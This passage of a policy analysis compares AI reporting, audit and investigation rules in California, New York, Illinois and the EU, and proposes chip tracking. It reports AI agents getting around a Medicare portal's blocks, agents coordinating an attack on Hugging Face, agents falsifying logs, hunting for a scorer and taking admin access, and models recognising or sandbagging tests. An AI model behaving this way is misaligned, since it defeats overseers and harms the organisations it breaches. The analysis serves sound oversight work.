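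New York may be able to close this gap without a new statute, because the Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A notice at the start of training seems to qualify, although developers could argue that the legislature would have included such an important duty if it had wanted one.

Without such notices, even specialists have to guess who is training what. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relied on estimates by Epoch AI. It counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI, and inferred that California's and New York's laws would cover just those two companies. Yet The Paypers names Anthropic among the companies that must register. Mostly, only developers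 know how much computing power each model took to train, so legislators are setting thresholds with poor information about which companies the laws will cover.

### Testing and use inside the company

Suppose that tests in June show the example model to be alarmingly good at designing pathogens. Under the 2023 order, the company would have had to report the result to the federal government. Neither state law requires it to tell anyone until September, when it must publish a summary of its risk assessments with the release. A dangerous ability alone does not count as an incident in either state. In Europe the company must keep technical records, including test results, and hand them over if the Commission's AI Office asks, but the office might not know that there is a worrying result to ask about.

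Internal deployment begins on 5 July, when the engineers start using the model. Both state laws count a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so internal use triggers no public report. Large frontier developers must still send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

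If the example company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, the summary covering its new model is due on 30 September, ten days after the public release. By then the engineers will have been using the model for more than twelve weeks. California law also lets developers choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and they tell the state in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to the change.

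The words "any assessment" also allow delay, because neither law sets a deadline for assessing a model that a developer's staff are already using. The developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages the risks of internal use, so in practice each company decides when an assessment is required. A careful company might assess a model before any staff use it, while another might wait until use becomes "extensive", a term the laws do not define.

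A better rule would require a company to notify the government before it starts using a model internally, and to describe briefly what the model will be allowed to do, such as run experiments or change the company's code. A regulator needs this information most when copies of a model are helping to build the next one, because that work could advance a lot in three months.

### Release, updates and retirement

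Reporting rules cover release more fully than any other stage. California and New York both require the example company to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases its model on 20 September. Every frontier developer must state the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a few other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can publish the report at the moment of release, so state officials may read it at the same time as the first customers.

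European officials are likely to learn more. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Those who sign agree to give the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time a model goes on the market. The report is much fuller than California's public summaries, but it still arrives after the main decisions have been made.

In a survey by Schuett and colleagues in April and May 2023, 72.5 per cent of respondents agreed that AI laboratories should notify a state actor before deploying a model, and 98 per cent agreed that they should assess the model's risks first. The survey asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), notification averaged 0.9, one of the five lowest scores, and risk assessment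 averaged 1.9.

The gap suggests that people who wanted laboratories to be careful were less sure that governments should be involved. A large majority still supported notification. Respondents from the laboratories agreed with the practices more on average than those from academia or civil society, so the support didn't come from outsiders eager to restrain the industry. But the researchers chose participants for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and asked what laboratories should do rather than what the law should require, so the results are weak evidence that experts in general would support a law requiring notification.

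It can be unclear whether an update requires a new report. In December the example company gives its model the ability to operate a customer's computer. Both states require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, and the company's own framework defines when a modification is substantial. If that definition covers only additional training, a powerful new tool may not count. The experts were also less united on updates, and 13.7 per cent disagreed that laboratories should treat them similarly to new models, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

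When the company withdraws the model a few years later, it doesn't have to tell anyone. Customers can no longer use the model, but its parameters may remain on the company's servers, where a thief or a careless employee could copy them. New York would require a new disclosure statement if the company sold the model to someone else. A sensible retirement notice would record whether the company had deleted the parameters and, if not, who was guarding them.

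### Reporting incidents

Incident reports have tighter deadlines than anything else in these laws, but the definitions are narrow. California and New York recognise the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results
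- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If criminals stole the example model's parameters in November and had not yet hurt anyone, the company would not have to report the theft in either state. The laws should surely require a report at that stage, because the authorities have the best chance of preventing injuries before the thieves have used the model.

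California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York gives them 72 hours. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the code that sets this deadline, counts from when a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone its report by investigating until it is certain. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

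The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. Every frontier developer has these duties, but in both states only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report an incident.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to CSIS, the Code of Practice adds deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. CSIS's figures also show that California, Illinois and Massachusetts all allow 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger, so its conclusion that developers get longer to report in Europe than under most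 American bills is not generally true. If someone stole the example model's parameters, the developer would have five days to report the theft in Europe but would face no deadline in California.

CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including six state bills and Anthropic's own proposal for legislation. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework in some form. Incident reporting was common but not universal, and Michigan's bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS also found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice had become law. This pattern probably explains why the laws regulate release so much more strictly than training. The leading companies were already publishing safety documents with their new models, so a legal duty to do so added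 little to their work.

The table compares the main duties to report or publish. The American federal column covers the 2023 order and the quarterly reports proposed in 2024.

| Stage | US federal (revoked January 2025) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Quarterly notice of work planned within six months | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | None | Company registration, renewed every two years |
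| Start of training | In the next quarterly notice | No separate notice | None | None |
| Testing | Red-teaming results, in answers due within 30 days of questions | Records available to the AI Office on request | None until release | None until release |
| Internal use | No separate notice | No separate notice | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
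| Release | No separate notice | Safety report to the AI Office from signatories of the Code | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release |
| Major update | In the next quarterly notice, if covered | Updated safety report from signatories of the Code | New public report if the change is substantial | New public report if the change is substantial |
| Serious incident | No separate deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
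| Retirement | None | None | None | None, unless the model changes hands |

A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would widen the definition of an incident. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, deception of the developer and loss of control. The act would also create a public federal registry of large frontier developers.

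### The Medicare test

An incident in Australia shows why these details matter. In June 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model by having an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, look up public spending on medicines. A statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It accessed non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

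The agent first entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. OpenAI sent the news to a publicly available email address. It took 44 to 74 days to discover the breach, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell Services Australia, for a total of 84 days.

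OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

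California's law was in force throughout but would almost certainly not have helped. Nobody was injured, and an incident involving aggregate statistics falls far short of a catastrophe. The law's deception clause concerns a model that deceives its own developer, but this agent evaded the portal's blocks. Even a qualifying report would have gone to California officials, within 15 days. The law lets those officials share such reports with the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

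New York's law would have failed for the same reason had it been in force. It defines an incident in the same way, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied. The European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the case better, but it is doubtful that the European rules applied, because the model had not been released and the portal was in Australia. If they did, the report would have gone to Brussels. The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control trigger might have covered the breach, depending on how a court read it, but that report would have gone to Washington.

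If developers had been required to notify an organisation within 72 hours of having good reason to believe their agent had entered its system, the second period would have been cut to three days and the whole delay to between 47 and 77 days. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. The rule should cover unauthorised access even if nobody is hurt, and the report should go to the affected organisation as well as the government.

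A reporting deadline would leave most of the delay in place, because more than half of it came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found the breach only when it reviewed its records after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do during tests and to review the records within days. It might also need outsiders to check that they had done so.

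The Australian government lost time as well. Tom's Hardware reported that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Services Australia took another five days to tell the country's cyber security centre. A reporting law therefore needs someone in government who is expecting the message. New York's requirement that companies name three contacts would be a good rule for governments too.

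### Secrecy, overload and the power to act

Developers object that reports would expose trade secrets. A training plan can reveal how much a company is spending and when its next product will arrive, which would help a rival. The existing laws deal with this fairly well. California and New York let companies remove trade secrets from their published documents, but companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. A notice at the start of training could also be confidential, and it would need only the planned size, the dates and the location of the computers. It would not have to describe the training method, which is the secret companies most want to keep, and Altman suggested a similar limit on disclosure in 2015.

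The danger of leaks is harder to dismiss, because a summary of how a model might escape its developer's oversight would interest foreign spies and ordinary criminals. A government office that held such summaries from every large developer would be an obvious target. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know, and New York to those authorised to know. But New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and they could leak from any of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would be safer than email, but someone who broke into a shared system could steal more. The best protection is to collect less information. Officials need to know promptly that a large model is in training,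 but they can inspect its most sensitive test results at the developer's office without keeping a copy.

Notices of training are unlikely to create the flood of unread reports that some people expect, because very few companies can afford a run above 10^26 FLOP. Incident reports could be far more numerous. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. If a law required a report for each, one company could have filed more than a hundred. Removing the injury requirement from the state laws would make the reports more useful but also greatly increase their number.

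The usual remedy is to sort reports by severity, as the European Code does. Both states already require officials to review every incident report from a developer, but let them choose whether to review reports from the public. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running the system, so it can hire more reviewers as the work grows without more taxpayer money. The Paypers reported that the state's new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. The arrangement is promising, but nobody will know whether it works until reports start arriving in 2027.

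The most serious objection is that a government can receive a notice without having the power to act on it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no specific standards for developers' disclosures and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework, following it and reporting on time, as long as it made no materially false statements about those risks.

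Supporters can reply that information is often useful even without the power to forbid anything. Services Australia could repair its portal without a licensing system once it knew about the hole. Legislators can also use reports to learn which dangers are real before they write stricter rules, and a company that must describe a risk to officials may try harder to reduce it. These are good reasons to require reports of accidents and security breaches, because whoever receives the warning can usually act on it.

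The case for expecting reporting alone to restrain superintelligence is much weaker. If finishing the system or using it at all is dangerous, a notice helps only if somebody can respond in time. New York's office could add a rule requiring notice of training runs, and it might then learn in January that a company planned to start an exceptionally dangerous run in March. The RAISE Act would not give the office authority to stop that run.

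## Checking what developers report

Suppose the example company omits its alarming June results on pathogen design from its public report in September and states there that the tests found no serious danger. To catch the omission, an official would need evidence the company did not publish, such as internal records, access to the model or an employee's account.

### Documents first, then the model

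The European Commission probably has the strongest legal powers to obtain such evidence. Its AI Office has been able to use them on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

The mildest formal power is to demand documents. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the records it must already keep and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission does not have to suspect an offence first. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for the reply.

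If the Commission asked the example company for every test result on biological weapons, the company would be legally required to disclose its June result. But a broad request might produce thousands of pages, while a narrow one might miss the relevant test.

The Commission can also test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can run tests only if it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through an API or other technical means. An API lets outside software send the model tasks and receive its answers. Independent experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. A company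 that fails to provide access risks a fine.

This would be the most direct check on the example company, because the testers could set the June tasks again. Many companies run filters that block dangerous requests, and the testers would have to ask for the version without them, since tests of the filtered version may reveal little about the model underneath. Neither article mentions entering a company's offices or questioning its staff, and access to a model will not show why somebody left a result out. In September 2026, the Commission was also still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise.

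Under Article 93, the AI Office can then require a developer to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter. Binding commitments may remove a danger quickly, but they may also end the inquiry before anyone has established what went wrong.

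### Europe's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the office had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

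Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned model safety and security, independent testing, and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Under a different part of the Act, which covers AI systems rather than the models inside them, a company may ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for answering incorrectly. Under Article 91, however, the developer has no choice and "shall supply the information requested".

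In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The topics Virkkunen listed match Mondaq's first set, so these may be the August requests rather than new ones.

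*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the inquiry was still open in mid-October and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all. Some argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission can investigate an escape but cannot check beforehand whether the test was safe. If a court rejects that reading, the Commission may have no power over a model until the developer starts selling it.

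### Hiring an inspector

Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers must hire the auditors themselves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

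The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

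An auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. A developer that fails to get the audit done faces a civil penalty.

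Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper points out that no provision gives the state an explicit right to the full version. Oddly, this means a private firm paid by the developer can see more than the state can. The attorney general could presumably seek the full version in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue first.

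An audit would probably expose the example company's omission, because the auditor could compare the public summary with the June results. But the first audit is not due until 2028, after the model went on sale in September 2027. The auditor also does not have to retest the model, so an audit is a better check on whether a company kept its promises than on whether its tests were good.

California's legislators have considered who should be allowed to do this work. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a good reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency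 and let the public report their misconduct. Enrolment may help remove dishonest auditors, but it does not define a thorough audit. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

### Evaluators and employees inside the company

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for a long period, could follow a model through training and internal use, while an annual auditor arrives after the main decisions have been made. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to using them. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

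Such an evaluator might have seen the example company's June results as they came in. But the company has only promised to give access, and the evaluator's access depends on the terms the company agrees to. If the company later withholds a document, the evaluator can object or resign, but the pledge doesn't give any official the power to demand the document. The pledges would be much more useful if evaluators could report to a regulator without the company's permission.

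Employees often already know things that an evaluator would have to discover. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

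Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who ran the pathogen tests would qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the results might not. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. This part of the Act does not mention reports to journalists.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these protections go beyond California's and that New York's law has none. That is a serious gap, because officials can learn from a tip which document to ask for. But an employee can be mistaken or hold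 a grudge, so officials still need a way to check the claim.

### Federal inquiries

American investigators can also use general powers that are not specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Because it pursues deception, the FTC would be better suited to investigating the example company's false report than a dangerous model that its developer described honestly.

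Axios reported in September that Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A senator's letter has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and a witness who defies it risks contempt proceedings. Congress can ask about almost anything relevant to future legislation, so its inquiries can cover more than the FTC's, but few congressional offices could analyse a million entries in a computer log.

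| Tool | What starts it | What the investigator can see | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU document request | A Commission decision, sometimes at the scientific panel's request | Required records and other information needed to judge compliance | Possible fine |
| EU model evaluation | Insufficient documents or a possible systemic risk | The model and, on request, its source code | Possible fine |
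| Illinois audit | A yearly duty from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Civil penalty for failing to have an audit |
| Embedded evaluator | A company's pledge | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal penalty under the pledge |
| Whistleblower | An employee's concern | What the employee knows | Retaliation is illegal in Illinois and California for covered employees |
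| FTC inquiry | The agency's decision | Documents, written answers and testimony | Court order |
| Senate inquiry | A senator or committee | Voluntary answers, or documents and testimony under subpoena | Contempt proceedings if there is a subpoena |

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of an outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face. No authority ordered the investigation. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

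OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They spent six days there in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data in their drafts. They received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning,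 and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed more than three quarters of the transcripts. During the first two visits, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they got 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

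METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

One of METR's checks would be useful in any investigation. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If a company withheld transcripts, some messages would have no identifiable author, so this check can expose missing records. It cannot reveal communication that is missing from both the messages and the transcripts, and both came from OpenAI.

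There was so much evidence that METR used one of the models under investigation to help read it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only two million, one person would need more than 50 years of full-time reading to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

These assistants made errors. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. Another described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the assistants' analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected any.

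The remaining 95 per cent or so of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had deactivated this model, so METR could not question it. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The split matters to the European dispute too, because the argument that the AI Act exempts unreleased models is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has made public.

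The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that these could take weeks or months and suggested narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

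Some evidence may also have changed before METR saw it. Agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of computers that hosted the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A legal demand made afterwards would not solve this problem, so developers need to keep copies of agents' records where the agents cannot reach them.

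### Dependence on the company

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. It also cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

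An investigator that refuses a fee is still not independent if the company decides whether there will be another investigation. METR acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

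Developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors and can switch the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee cannot depend on the result. Regulators could reduce the problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to. American air-crash investigators can compel evidence, and airlines cannot edit the investigators' reports. The closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to appoint independent experts under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

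Compelling a company to provide information can also make it less forthcoming. OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first offered and raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company under a legal order might have handed over only what the order specified. Voluntary cooperation probably works best when the company knows that an official can compel it to answer if it stops cooperating.

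### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. This is a problem even for an independent investigator with full access, and one that financial auditors do not have. Artificial tasks can be easy to spot because they feature invented companies and convenient opportunities to misbehave. Developers and outside testers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a task looks like a test.

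The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and tried to anticipate how they would be scored. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify or delete the evidence. Their behaviour shows that models can adapt to the checks they expect, though it does not establish how the agents would have acted in ordinary work.

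A simple calculation shows what this can do to test results. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a certain rate in real use and in tests it does not recognise, but never in tests it does recognise:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves 1 time in 100 but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests, investigators will see misbehaviour in about 1 test in 1,000. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low.

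A failed test is therefore good evidence that a model can misbehave, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Tests of ability have the same weakness, because a model might do badly on purpose. If the example company's model had hidden its skill with pathogens in June, the September report would have been wrong even though nobody at the company had lied. An auditor or whistleblower would have had no concealed result to find.

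Investigators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, which the Commission asked about in its first requests. Regulators should not accept a test score as proof of compliance without this comparison. But records of use exist only once people are using the model, which is too late if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

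## Finding training that nobody has declared

Even with all the powers described so far, an investigator must know whom to investigate. Suppose a law required developers to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the example company started a second run in secret. An auditor might happen to find it a year later, but until then nobody would know to ask for its test results. Officials would have to find the run from traces it left outside the company's own reports.

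A training run of that size leaves a lot of evidence. The developer has to buy or rent thousands of specialised chips and needs a site to house them. The electricity company knows how much power the site draws. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider has a contract and billing records. The engineers running it know what they are working on, and one of them may object to it.

### How much hardware a run needs

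A simple formula gives the number of chips:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies bought from 2023 onwards, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large training run are often idle while they wait for data or for other chips, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900.

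Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, planned for a hypothetical future chip three times as fast as the H100. The table assumes 100 days of training and 40 per cent efficiency throughout.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
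| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 4 × 10^14 | 2,900 | 29,000 | 87,000 |
| B200 | 9 × 10^14 | 1,300 | 12,900 | 38,600 |
| Shavit's hypothetical chip | 1.2 × 10^15 | 960 | 9,600 | 28,900 |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a year, 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 H100s. Training at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the chip's peak speed, would reduce the number further.

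If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 29,000 of them draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost about $870 million. Renting them for the 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, which is one reason to watch cloud companies as well as chip buyers.

Nobody can assemble that much hardware without suppliers noticing. But many data centres draw 40 megawatts for ordinary reasons, and Shavit points out that training a harmful model looks the same from outside as training a beneficial one. Officials therefore need to know both where the chips are and what they are being used for, and the location is much easier to find out.

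### Keeping track of chips

The idea of supervising AI through its hardware draws heavily on Shavit's paper and on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. It depends on the fact that very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips.

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report a sale or disposal. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Officials could use the registry to list everyone who owned more than, say, 5,000 advanced chips, and the list would probably be short enough to check by hand.

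Location checks would show whether a chip was still where its owner said it was. In the signal-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method gives only a chip's approximate location and can't show what the chip is computing.

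Congress has come close to requiring such checks for exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include site inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

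According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the bill in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, disputed that the technology was ready, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The announcement settles most of the argument about basic feasibility, but it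 does not show that the software would still work if a determined owner tried to defeat it.

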